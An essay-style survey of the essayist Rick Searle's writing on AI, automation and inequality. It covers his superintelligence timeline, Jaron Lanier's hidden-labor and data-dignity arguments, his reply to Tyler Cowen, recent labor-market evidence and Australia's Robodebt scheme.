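# Rick Searle on AI, automation and the political economy of technology

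## Who Rick Searle is and what he asks about AI

Rick Searle (born 1972) is an essayist and educator who writes the blog Utopia or Dystopia. He wrote most of his essays on artificial intelligence in 2014 and 2015. They belong to the political economy of technology, the study of how ownership, law and political power shape how a technology is used and determine who benefits from it. Their main subject is automation, the use of machines for work that people used to do. Searle asks who gains and who loses as automation spreads. He worries that it will weaken the middle class and help bring back oligarchy, or rule by a small and wealthy group.

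On the About page of his blog, Utopia or Dystopia, Searle describes a "utopian-dystopian tradition" made up of the visions of paradise, transformation and doom that have enchanted people through history, their effect on human thought, and the periodic attempts to realize them on earth. He wants to understand present political ideologies and trends in the light of that tradition. The blog did not start out being about AI, but AI is part of its subject because the writers who imagined perfect or ruined societies considered what artificial minds and genetic engineering would do to a society long before anyone could build them. In *Slavery's past and disturbingly likely future*, an essay on the blog, he writes that people draw their nightmares about the future from their own worst history. This helps explain why his forecasts tend to draw on the past. When he answers the economist Tyler Cowen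 on the future of work, for instance, he compares the America of the 2040s with the Britain of the 1840s.

Much of the blog's material also appeared at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. Searle told a reader that most of its writers are transhumanists, people who favor using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. He tries to avoid the label but is "certainly sympathetic to many of their positions." But in *Koestler, Kurzweil, Wakefulness* (2012) he criticized the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity, the idea that exponential growth in computing power will produce machines that match human intelligence and then quickly exceed it. Searle called this "the mother of all utopias." He doubted that it was inevitable, and he objected that Kurzweil, who opposes regulating technology, leaves citizens no say in the world they and their children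 will live in.

He wrote all this while working full-time, and he has few other publications. He and Jeffrey White edited *Rethinking machine ethics in the age of ubiquitous technology* (2015), and he contributed chapters on algorithms and democracy and on robots in warfare. His essay on recovering the idea of utopia won a prize in a 2014 contest run by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which supports research in physics and cosmology. A fuller version became a chapter of *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* (2016). On the contest's forum, he described himself as "a utopian with a lower case u."

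### The automation debate of 2013 to 2015

When Searle turned to AI, economists and journalists were already arguing about technological unemployment, in which machines take over people's work and new jobs do not replace the old ones. Cowen's book *Average Is Over* (2013) argued, in Mother Jones' summary (2013), that smart machines would put a great many people out of work over the next few decades. A small number of very smart people would do really well, while the broad middle class would face bleak, low-paying jobs if it had jobs at all. The economist James Bessen replied that people had predicted this since Karl Marx and had generally been wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, put a similar question to Cowen: the Industrial Revolution automated a lot of work too, so why should this time be different? Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the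 Industrial Revolution* (2013) offered the answer that the new machines would do cognitive as well as manual work, so economic growth would mean more employment for robots and no more for people. Then, in *The Second Machine Age*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued, as Prospect reported, that technology had reached an "inflection point" after robotics and AI "suddenly got very good." Much of the disagreement is about where displaced workers can go. Bessen's appeal to history works if machines take over some kinds of task and leave others to people, but it gives little comfort if they can take over nearly all of them.

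### Present AI and distant AI

People were also debating whether machines would one day outthink humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence* (2014), and a number of prominent people thought the whole subject rested on a misunderstanding. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published on November 14, Jaron Lanier (2014) attacked the idea that computers are a kind of person and must inevitably surpass us. On November 30, Searle published his essay *Is AI a Myth?* on Utopia or Dystopia.

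Rick Searle set Lanier beside several other sceptics. One was the philosopher John Searle (no known relation), whose "Chinese Room" thought experiment aims to show that a computer can be very clever without knowing anything. Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, had warned that "neural" networks resemble real brains far less than their name suggests. The philosopher Alva Noë had compared Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to a clock, which keeps time without knowing what time it is.

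These people object to the way others describe the AI that already exists. Searle points out that none of them claims human-level machine intelligence is impossible or bases an argument on machines lacking a soul. He therefore separates two subjects that the public argument had combined. The first is the distant prospect of machines as intelligent as people and what they would mean for the survival of the species. The second is what AI does now, and he thinks mistakes about this already matter for "research sustainability, economic equality, and political power."

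Searle worries that AI research could enter another "AI winter," a collapse of funding and interest like that of the 1980s. If progress falls short of the hype, investors and governments withdraw, the field becomes a joke, the best minds go elsewhere and cranks move in, which drives away still more money. He thought another winter this century was about as likely as not. On equality and power he follows Lanier, who argues that companies present the work of unpaid people as the intelligence of a machine. Searle goes further and expects AI to improve gradually over "the next half-century" until machines can perform perhaps the majority of human occupations. He sees this as part of a wider trend that is eroding the middle class and restoring oligarchy. He therefore considers keeping machines in the service of the broader human interest a "necessary prelude" to dealing with truly intelligent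 ones.

The distinction is useful, and others soon drew a similar one. In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and to John Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI, but found that both men's arguments barely addressed Bostrom's. Someone can accept everything the sceptics say about Watson and still worry about the machines of 2060. Rick Searle had seen this, and he agreed with Bostrom that people would want to control such machines, but he thought there was plenty of time. In *2040's America will be like 1840's Britain, with robots?*, his reply to Cowen, he set aside the distant question of whether AI will ever replace us as "not of interest to me here" and called technological prediction beyond a limited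 horizon "a fool's game."

### What he expected of superintelligence

In the comments on Utopia or Dystopia, one reader doubted that AI would take off on its own and expected computers to assist human thinking instead. Searle agreed, saying he did not believe in the Singularity as an "intelligence explosion," a chain reaction in which a machine of roughly human ability designs a better one, which designs a better one still. (He typed "not" twice, but the rest of the reply makes his meaning clear.) He was more troubled by a narrower kind of AI, good at finding patterns in scientific data, that might produce theories and techniques people could use but not understand.

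He gave no argument against the explosion there, but his 2012 essay on Kurzweil suggests one. In that essay he discussed Arthur Koestler's history of science, which had shown that knowledge advances unevenly, with long plateaus and even retreats, so nobody should expect a steep curve to continue indefinitely. This is a fair reason to doubt that an explosion is inevitable, but it doesn't rule one out.

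Another reader asked whether a machine might be intelligent without being conscious, and Searle thought it could. He adopted a definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and pointed out that chess programs, immune systems and bee colonies all behave intelligently without being conscious. He described consciousness as an awareness of one's situation that people share with many animals, and self-consciousness as the further ability to explain one's own behavior as if from outside. He wrote that machines in 2014 were only beginning to approach consciousness and were nowhere near self-consciousness, which would require them to understand the meaning of language.

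He concluded from this that a superintelligence without consciousness would have gaps between its "internalized" world and the real one, and that these gaps would make it much less threatening than some people think. He thought the real danger would be people who hacked it and "knew very well what they were doing."

Searle's argument is weakest where he infers that a machine without consciousness would have gaps in its picture of the world that keep us safe. He had just accepted a definition of superintelligence as being extremely good at achieving goals in all sorts of environments. A machine with a badly mistaken picture of the world would fail at many of its goals, so it would hardly qualify. If its picture is good enough for it to succeed, the gaps offer little protection. Gaps can also make a powerful system dangerous, because it can do damage by misjudging its surroundings. His point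 about hacking holds up better because it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. It also fits the rest of his work, where the trouble usually comes from the people who control machines rather than the machines themselves.

### The estimate of 2083

Searle thought there should be enough time to work out what human-level intelligence means and how to control it. He wrote that, according to Bostrom, top AI researchers gave a 90% probability of human-level machine intelligence "between 2075 and 2090." He took the midpoint, rounded it up to 2083 and counted 69 years from 2014, which he considered short in the grand scheme of things but long in human affairs. He added that even Lanier expected humanlike machines by around 2100.

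The figures go back to a survey that Bostrom carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence," which they defined as a machine able to match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. The median answers were these:

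| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Searle's 2075 matches the 90% date for all respondents. It also matches the date for the most-cited authors in the table Bostrom printed in his book. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reproduces that table, which differs slightly from the one in the paper. Only the Greek group's date is near 2090, and just 26 of its roughly 250 members replied.

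The larger problem is that Searle treated the 90% date, the year by which an expert would be nearly certain that the machine exists, as the year in which it "emerges." Respondents thought the machine as likely as not to exist by 2040, which was 26 years away instead of 69. The early end of the range also matters for judging how long there is to prepare. The median respondent saw a 10% chance by 2022, only eight years after Searle wrote.

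In fairness to Searle, the survey was rough. Only 31% of those invited answered, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who attend such a conference are hardly neutral on whether it can be built. A few respondents chose dates very far in the future, which raised the mean for the 50% question to 2081, close to Searle's figure. Late dates also remained respectable for years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Horowitz (2022) reported a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers put even odds on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, though under a stricter definition that covered almost every task people can do.

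Progress since Searle made his estimate in 2014 has made 2083 look decades too late. As of December 2026, machines do not yet carry out most professions, but the experts' date of 2040 looks much more accurate than his, and it could also turn out to be too late. Searle may expect a different date today.

### Whether the division still holds

Searle's timetable had a problem even in 2014. He expected machines to be capable of perhaps the majority of human occupations within half a century, so by about 2064. He treats this as the gradual advance of ordinary AI, but Müller and Bostrom's survey defined human-level AI in almost exactly those terms when it asked respondents for dates. He seems to have had something richer in mind for the distant future, "truly intelligent artifacts" that understand language and perhaps themselves, but he took the date for them from that survey, which asked about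 jobs.

So the division works better between two questions than between two periods. The first is who profits from AI and who decides what it is for, which would need an answer even if progress stopped tomorrow. The second is whether people can control a machine as capable as they are, and answering one question does not answer the other.

Searle's order for addressing the two questions is harder to defend. He thought there was not much to do about the distant question "for a few decades at the least," and that advice depends entirely on the 69 years. Without them, people have to face both questions at once. A defender of Searle could still argue that ownership comes first, because whoever owns the most capable systems will have the largest say in how cautiously anyone builds the next ones. Those who fear that such systems will escape control altogether can reply that ownership matters much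 less if nobody can control the machine.

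## The human work behind AI, and Searle's use of Jaron Lanier

Searle's answer to the question of who profits from AI begins with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped found the field of virtual reality and now works at Microsoft Research. In *Is AI a Myth?*, on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle takes over an argument from *The Myth Of AI*, the talk that Lanier had published about two weeks earlier. It has four steps:

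1. Search engines, translation programs and recommendation systems work by combining the decisions of a great many people.
2. Calling the result artificial intelligence hides those people and lets companies leave them unpaid.
3. It is therefore false that human intelligence is becoming superfluous. Companies have captured it and repackaged it.
4. Talk of AI as a person serves the owners of the machines, as talk of a god once served a priesthood.

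Lanier supplied the example of the translators and the comparison with religion. The phrase "captured, hidden, and repackaged as AI" and the examples of search, Spotify and Pandora are Searle's.

### What the programs take from people

Lanier's main example is machine translation. For three decades, Lanier says, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere did better by matching new documents phrase by phrase with a huge collection of real translations. The results were rough but readable, and Lanier calls them a benefit to the world. News and slang change daily, so the companies need fresh examples every day. Lanier objects that they take these from millions of translators who don't know about it and get nothing for it.

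Searle extends this to Google Translate, search and the recommendations of Spotify, Pandora, Amazon and Netflix. He writes on Utopia or Dystopia that these services "aggregate and compress decisions made by actually intelligent human beings" whom the user never sees. He considers a digital assistant more a "very cleverly crafted marketing tool" than a new form of intelligence.

Lanier had a lower opinion of recommendations than Searle's list suggests. He thought Netflix's suggestions mainly distracted customers from how few films it had to stream. With Amazon, nobody could tell whether the program was measuring people's tastes or shaping them, because many of the choices it learned from were responses to its own earlier suggestions. Since that data partly reflects the program's own suggestions, Searle's first step is more convincing for translation than for playlists.

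Lanier's argument is even more convincing for language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because they learn from vast amounts of text by scientists, writers and entertainers. He has applied it to these models himself. According to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he told an audience there in April that AI is not an object but "a collaboration of humans," and that the people who contributed should not vanish from what the models produce.

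But the systems of 2026 also learn by reinforcement. The program tries many answers to a problem, a test scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In mathematics the test can be a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, so nobody has to supply the solution. AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved. Unlike a translated phrase, such a proof can't be a compressed copy of decisions that people had already made.

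As someone on Lanier's side can point out, people wrote the text the system started from, as well as the axioms, the checker and most of the problems. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and nobody describes a new theorem as the repackaged intelligence of its discoverer's teachers. At Brown, Lanier compared the credit he wants with citation in science, where, he said, "we don't erase each other." The comparison suits the newer systems well, because a scientist who cites earlier work still claims to have added something. It supports the claim that the people behind AI deserve credit, which is weaker than Searle's claim that the intelligence is theirs.

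### Whether the name keeps people unpaid

Lanier says companies give their services a face and a name, such as Siri or Cortana, and customers can believe the service is a freestanding creature only by ignoring all the people whose data keeps it running. These people's contribution is hidden labor, human work that an AI system depends on but that its users do not see and its owners may not pay for.

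Lanier rejects the usual argument that free or cheap services compensate people for their contributions. He distinguishes between formal and informal benefits. A musician who lives on informal benefits has to play a gig every day, and earns nothing on a day when they or their child is sick. Formal benefits such as savings, property and steady employment exist because people are fragile in this way, and a free translation program is no substitute for them. This is a good reply to the claim that free services are enough compensation, though it doesn't establish how much people are owed.

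The claim about the name is harder to accept. If Google had called its program a statistical phrase matcher, it would still have had no reason to pay translators, since it could collect their work from the web for free and nobody could stop it. According to Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Lanier likened a language model to Wikipedia on the podcast *StarTalk*, except that the contributions are far less voluntary and the people far less visible. Nobody thinks Wikipedia is a mind, yet its writers are unpaid. The mythology may make people slower to ask for money, but law and bargaining power seem to explain much more of why they don't get any.

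Neither Lanier's talk nor Searle's essay considers the people who are paid, often badly, for work on AI that users never see. NPR's *Is your data getting colonized?* (2026) describes how companies sell AI as autonomous although people do much of the work of training it, many of them overseas and for less than Americans earn. Some scholars call this "data colonialism." Robotics has created a new kind of demand. According to McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026), in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, companies are turning to workplaces for data because they have already scraped most of the text and images on the internet. A photograph with the article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, in May 2026 with cameras strapped to their heads to record their movements. Investment in robotics startups had reached about $10 billion a quarter.

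Searle was right that AI hides the people whose work it depends on, and this matters more now than when he wrote. But these workers are already paid, and the dispute is over how much they earn and who may use the recordings afterward. McCullough and her coauthors favor stronger labor laws and worker power, a more conventional remedy than Lanier's.

### From micropayments to data dignity

Lanier had set out his own remedy a year before the talk, in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). The book opens by comparing two photography companies. In the passage, which Lobo quotes in *The internet destroyed the middle class*, Lanier writes that Kodak employed more than 140,000 people at its height, while Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. His explanation is that a network needs many people to be worth anything, but only a few of them get paid.

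Lanier wanted to pay the people whose work AI programs draw on. He borrowed the mechanism from Ted Nelson, a pioneer of hypertext, who imagined a system that would track the sources of every remix and send their creators small sums. Hillman Foundation's *Jaron Lanier vs. Cyberplutocracy* explains that a translator would receive a micropayment each time a translation program drew on their example. Lanier wanted the payments to continue over time so that people could build wealth. In Nieman Lab's *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013), he said he was proposing "a freelance economy where freelancing earns you not just income but also wealth."

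Reviewers disagreed about how seriously to take this. Lucas, in *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, read the book as something of a utopia, part satirical "modest proposal" and part plan to save capitalism and its middle class. The libertarian magazine Reason credited Lanier with good intentions but called his prescriptions "a train wreck." Techdirt's *Jaron Lanier's Ignorance Of History, Basic Economics And Efficiency Is Getting Ridiculous* objected to the principle that anyone who does something free online deserves money because somebody benefits. This objection has some force, because people benefit from one another's unpaid acts all the time, and Lanier needs a reason why a translator should be paid for an example when a stranger isn't paid for good advice. His best reason is that a company sells the result, and that the sale reduces what the translator can earn.

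The proposal later became known as data dignity, which StarTalk's *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier* defines as the idea that data originates with people "and should be compensated as such." Lanier applied it to large AI models in a talk, UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023). A provenance calculation would estimate how much particular inputs had influenced a result, to show whom to credit.

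He has kept to this position, but royalties on old work have become a smaller part of his plan and new work a larger one. In *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (Eagleman, 2025), he discussed data dignity as an answer to how creative people will make a living. By May 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid*, he was arguing for a "creativity economy," in which people earn money from contributing to AI, including through kinds of creative work that don't exist yet. He prefers this to a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), which he considers unstable.

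In his essay, Searle objects that companies avoid paying people, but he does not propose micropayments or any other payment scheme. He asks only that society insist on machines that serve "the broader human interest."

### What the payments would come to

The main difficulty with data dignity is how little each person would be paid. If AI companies took in $100 billion a year and divided a tenth of it equally among a billion people whose data they used, each person would get $10 a year, which is too little to support a middle class.

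Lanier's provenance calculation would give more of the money to people whose work had more influence. If half of it went to the million most influential contributors, they would get $5,000 each and everyone else would get about $5. Some translators and novelists would welcome the extra income, but almost everyone's income would barely change. Paying all billion people $10,000 a year would cost $10 trillion, a hundred times the companies' total revenue in the example.

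Revenue may grow a great deal. If it reached $10 trillion, a tenth of it would come to $1,000 each. That is a substantial sum, but by then AI would presumably be doing much more of the work people now do for a living. A basic income would also distribute the same amount without having to calculate who had influenced what.

Pricing any one person's share is also difficult because removing that person's writing from the training data hardly changes the model. A contributor who bargains alone therefore has almost no leverage. Contributors as a group have far more, since there would be no model without their combined writing, so what people can charge depends on whether they bargain together. Lanier and the economist E. Glen Weyl recognized this in a 2018 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, which proposed organizations that would negotiate over data on behalf of their members.

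Authors have since shown that a group can get paid. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Each of roughly half a million books earned about $3,000, far more than the $10 in the example, because the group was small and had a legal claim. But the settlement is a poor precedent for data dignity. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment under American law. The authors won a one-time payment because of how the company had obtained its copies, whereas Lanier wants people to be paid because their work is useful, and for as long as it is.

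### Bill Gates and the superfluous worker

Searle's third step is aimed at people who think machines are making human intelligence unnecessary, and his example is Bill Gates. He writes that Gates would respond to technological unemployment by abolishing payroll and corporate income taxes and "scrapping the minimum wage," which would let businesses hire people at "dirt-cheap wages."

The words Searle attributes to Gates are a reporter's paraphrase from BGR's *Bill Gates*, a news article, which now reads "not raising the minimum wage" where Searle has "scrapping." Either Searle misquoted the article or BGR later corrected it. Gates was speaking at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, on March 13, 2014, according to the Christian Post's *Obama Supporter Bill Gates Doubts Minimum Wage Hike*. Asked about a higher minimum wage, he answered, "I worry about what that does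 to job creation," as quoted in Hot Air's *Bill Gates on minimum wage hike* (2014). He preferred the Earned Income Tax Credit, through which the government tops up low pay. He also said that governments will have to rely less on payroll taxes, because "society has a desire to have employment," according to the transcript in Heron's *Field Notes*. He wanted to tax consumption instead, and he repeated this in October 2014, as Fortune (2014) reported, before Searle's essay came out.

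Gates later also supported a tax on the machines themselves, in a 2017 interview republished by the World Economic Forum (2017), and Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that he still supported one in August 2026. He has fairly consistently aimed to make people cheaper to employ relative to machines. Searle could reasonably dislike parts of this program, but it is much milder than the one he attributed to Gates.

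The misquotation matters less to Searle's argument than a confusion about what Gates was predicting. In the BGR article, Gates expects that technology will "reduce demand for jobs," meaning that employers will want to hire fewer people. Searle replies that human intelligence is still at the heart of the machine, which is a claim about where the machine's abilities come from. Both claims can be true. A program's nursing abilities might come entirely from the recorded judgments of ten thousand nurses, and hospitals that bought it might still hire fewer nurses.

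Lanier's translators show the same thing. Lanier insists that they are nothing like the makers of buggy whips, whom the car made obsolete, because translation programs can't work without them. Yet he also reports a severe decline in their pay. One recorded translation can serve any number of customers, so a program can depend completely on translators while needing very few hours of their time. The people who supply the data also aren't necessarily the ones who lose their jobs. A company might pay a factory worker in Tamil Nadu to wear a camera, then sell a robot trained on the footage to a warehouse in Ohio. Paying the factory worker fairly wouldn't help a warehouse worker who lost their job to the robot.

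### Did the network destroy the middle class?

The sociologist Gina Neff also disputed Lanier's account of the middle class in *Who Owns the Future?*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog named after his book. She argued that he had misidentified the cause of its decline. Kodak and IBM had once offered long, stable careers, but the layoffs there and elsewhere that eliminated hundreds of thousands of middle-class jobs began before the commercial web existed. She pointed instead to weakened unions and to the political rhetoric of the 1980s, which praised individual risk-taking. In her research on the first internet companies, she found that young graduates had joined risky startups because secure jobs were already disappearing.

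Neff admitted that she had not read the whole book, and her commenters raised two good objections. One said that information work and networks were much older than the web, and that the telex and the fax machine had already changed how businesses operated. Another said that Lanier was really blaming the concentration of computing power in a few hands. Still, her dates seriously weaken the Kodak comparison. If Kodak was shedding workers long before Instagram existed, the rise of Instagram, with its 13 employees, can't explain all the job losses.

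This criticism applies less to Searle than to Lanier. Searle calls the rise of AI "just one part of an overall trend" that is weakening the middle class, which allows for other causes, such as unions and politics. But if the trend has several causes, paying people for their data would address only one of them.

### Gods, corporations and puppets

Lanier says that organized religion has often disempowered people in the name of a god when they were really supporting an elite, the god's priesthood. He sees the same pattern in the digital economy, where translators and everyone else who supplies data make a fortune for "whoever runs the top computers" and the owners can say that it is all for the AI. He compares this to telling people to build pyramids for a deity.

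Searle connects this with a US Supreme Court ruling that, he says, had recently declared corporations to be people. He seems to mean *Citizens United* (2010), which was about political spending; corporations had been legal persons for much longer. He says companies such as Google and Amazon are "essentially algorithms," so a company that counts as a person and a program that supposedly resembles one are becoming hard to tell apart. On Utopia or Dystopia, he writes that some of the biggest promoters of AI personhood also have an economic interest in having their companies seen as persons, which he thinks should make everyone "highly skeptical" of the idea.

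Lanier is gentler. He says that most believers in the mythology are good people whom he likes, and that he has done well out of the same economy himself. He also says he is criticizing the mythology, not the algorithms. Searle's suspicion is a fair reason to examine a claim closely, but it can't show that the claim is false, since people sometimes profit from believing something true. The financial interest is also less clear than Searle suggests. Corporate personhood is useful to shareholders because they can own a corporation, but if an AI were a person in the moral sense, its owners might have to stop selling it. They gain more when people say loosely that "the AI" made a decision, so that no particular human has to answer for it.

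Searle returned to the people behind the machine in a later Utopia or Dystopia essay, *John Gray and the Puppets of Gloom*, about a book by the philosopher John Gray. He still held, as he had in 2014, that machines could outperform people at some tasks without being conscious, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their intelligence is merely ours in disguise. He complained that Gray had lost sight of the "very real and relevant human beings (moral and immoral) behind our intelligent machines," and with them the political and economic questions. In 2014 Searle had mostly wanted to draw attention to the people whose work goes into AI. Here he was more concerned with whoever controls the machines, and he warned of "the dictatorship of the puppeteer." Paying every translator in full would still leave the puppeteer to decide what the machine is for.

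## Searle's reply to Tyler Cowen on work and poverty

*2040's America will be like 1840's Britain, with robots?* is Searle's review of Cowen's *Average Is Over*. It is about the people who will have to work beside machines or go without work because of them, whereas his essays on Lanier are about the people whose work goes into the machines. Searle published the review around New Year 2015, and a blog post, *Our Dystopian Future?* (2015), had quoted it as "a recent review" by January 12.

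### Cowen's forecast

According to Searle on Utopia or Dystopia, Cowen expects people and programs to do more and more work together in human-machine teams. Adrian Hon had imagined much the same in *A History of the Future in 100 Objects*, a fictional history of the 21st century in which "amplified teams" of people and AI work and play sports. Searle pairs the two writers because both are interested in AI that is less intelligent than humans.

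In Cowen's future, machines improve medical diagnosis and could replace judges, while teachers become coaches who keep students motivated. Some "teams" have no paid worker at all, as when shoppers scan their own groceries, a familiar kind of hidden labor. People whose skills complement the machines do well. Those who work badly with machines might still find jobs in marketing, because few people will have money to spare and it takes a human being to persuade them to spend it. Everyone else faces a shrinking safety net. Cowen doesn't expect a revolt, since aging societies are conservative and the old can outvote the young. He thinks the poor will get by on self-control and conscientiousness, which strict schools will teach them.

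Brookings' *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?* gives a similar account of the book, including a welfare state in which "we pay as much as we can afford to, and then no more." It also covers a more hopeful claim that Searle does not discuss. Cowen expects employers to measure each worker's value so precisely that motivation will matter more than family background. Brookings doubts this, because rich and poor will live in separate places and people often get ahead through connections.

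### Whether the team beats the machine

Cowen's model for the team is freestyle chess, in which players may consult any programs they like. In 2005, at the first of a series of tournaments, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, beat a Russian grandmaster and his partner, who also used programs. The partner's rating was above 2,600, and Cramton's was 1,685. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. Without computers, Cramton could have expected about one draw in a hundred games against a player rated 2,600.

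Searle says Cowen's moral is that the winners, in chess and later in the economy, will be those "most willing to defer to the decisions of the machine." He finds this "more than a little chilling." The amateurs were somewhat less deferential than that, since they ran several programs at once and were good at judging which one to trust when the programs disagreed. But this skill is valuable only while the programs make mistakes that a person can catch.

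*Being Kind to Parading Emperors*, a forum post, observes that anyone can now play chess at the highest level by following free software. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top games end in draws, which suggests that the humans now add very little. The best policy is to follow the program every time, so there is no need to pay a person to choose the moves.

Studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Medical diagnosis, one of Cowen's examples, is an example of the second case. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model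 Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Cowen was right that people would often do better to defer to AI, but this makes human-AI teams a poor long-term source of jobs. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so people are probably the stronger partner in fewer tasks now.

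Chess may still be a misleading guide to work. Bill Benzon, who blogs about culture and cognition, objected that chess has fixed rules and a finite number of possible games, while most jobs are open-ended. In such jobs, somebody has to work out what a client really wants and take the blame if the result is bad.

When people keep their jobs, AI doesn't always widen the gap between them, as Cowen expected it would. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The study didn't test the AI working alone, and it doesn't show how many agents the company will want in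 five years.

### Jobs and pay so far

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has been counting the jobs that AI has destroyed or created in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI, against 319,000 construction jobs from building data centers. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, the cuts go back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 of them came in October 2026. The cuts average roughly 5,000 a month over the whole period, in a country with about 160 million jobs.

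Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake because they measure different things. *高盛AI报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, explains that the first includes only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI. The second measures construction employment above its normal trend and may fall once the buildings are finished. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, adds that the bank hasn't shown how it counts the layoffs. A company might also prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales.

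There has been no mass unemployment, but there also hasn't been a recession to test the forecast. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs points out that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

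A market with little hiring is hardest on people who don't have a job yet, and layoff counts miss them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. They found that since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for how each firm was doing. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Faisal cites a study from the same Stanford laboratory that put the shortfall for young workers at about 19% by August 2026. But among people who do lose a job, older workers suffer more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that those aged 35 and over are hurt most and that finding work takes about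 five weeks longer.

Pay has changed much less. The Stanford team found the effect mainly in employment rather than wages. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They could rule out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks on its own.

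The figures for young workers are the best evidence for Cowen, who according to Brookings saw their troubles after the 2008 recession as "a harbinger of the new world of work to come." His view of marketing as a refuge for workers looks much weaker, because Wilkins lists it among the fields that AI is hurting most, along with graphic design, customer service and tech. Cowen could answer that he meant selling to the rich in person, which a program that writes advertisements doesn't replace, but that work would employ only a few of the many people who need a refuge.

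### Surveillance of the poor

Searle first complains that Cowen says too little about what being poor in this world would be like. Cowen describes companies using AI and consumer surveillance to pursue people with money. Searle says that the same tools, turned on the poor, would serve "the repo-man, and debt collector, parole officer, and cop." He expects the poor to face a society whose workings they can't see, where they struggle to find a responsible human being and people who claim to know better constantly "nudge" them. In *William Gibson Grocks the Future*, an essay from the same winter, he adds that differences in wealth and power will decide who gets any privacy.

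Australia soon provided an example. From 2015 its government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared what welfare claimants had reported earning with their tax records. The tax records gave income for a whole year, so the system divided it evenly into fortnights. If someone had earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits earning nothing, the system would count A$1,000 for every fortnight, treat the income during the benefit period as undeclared, and demand money back. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, but now claimants had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government sent private debt collectors after many who didn't.

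The scheme raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called it "neither fair nor legal," and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

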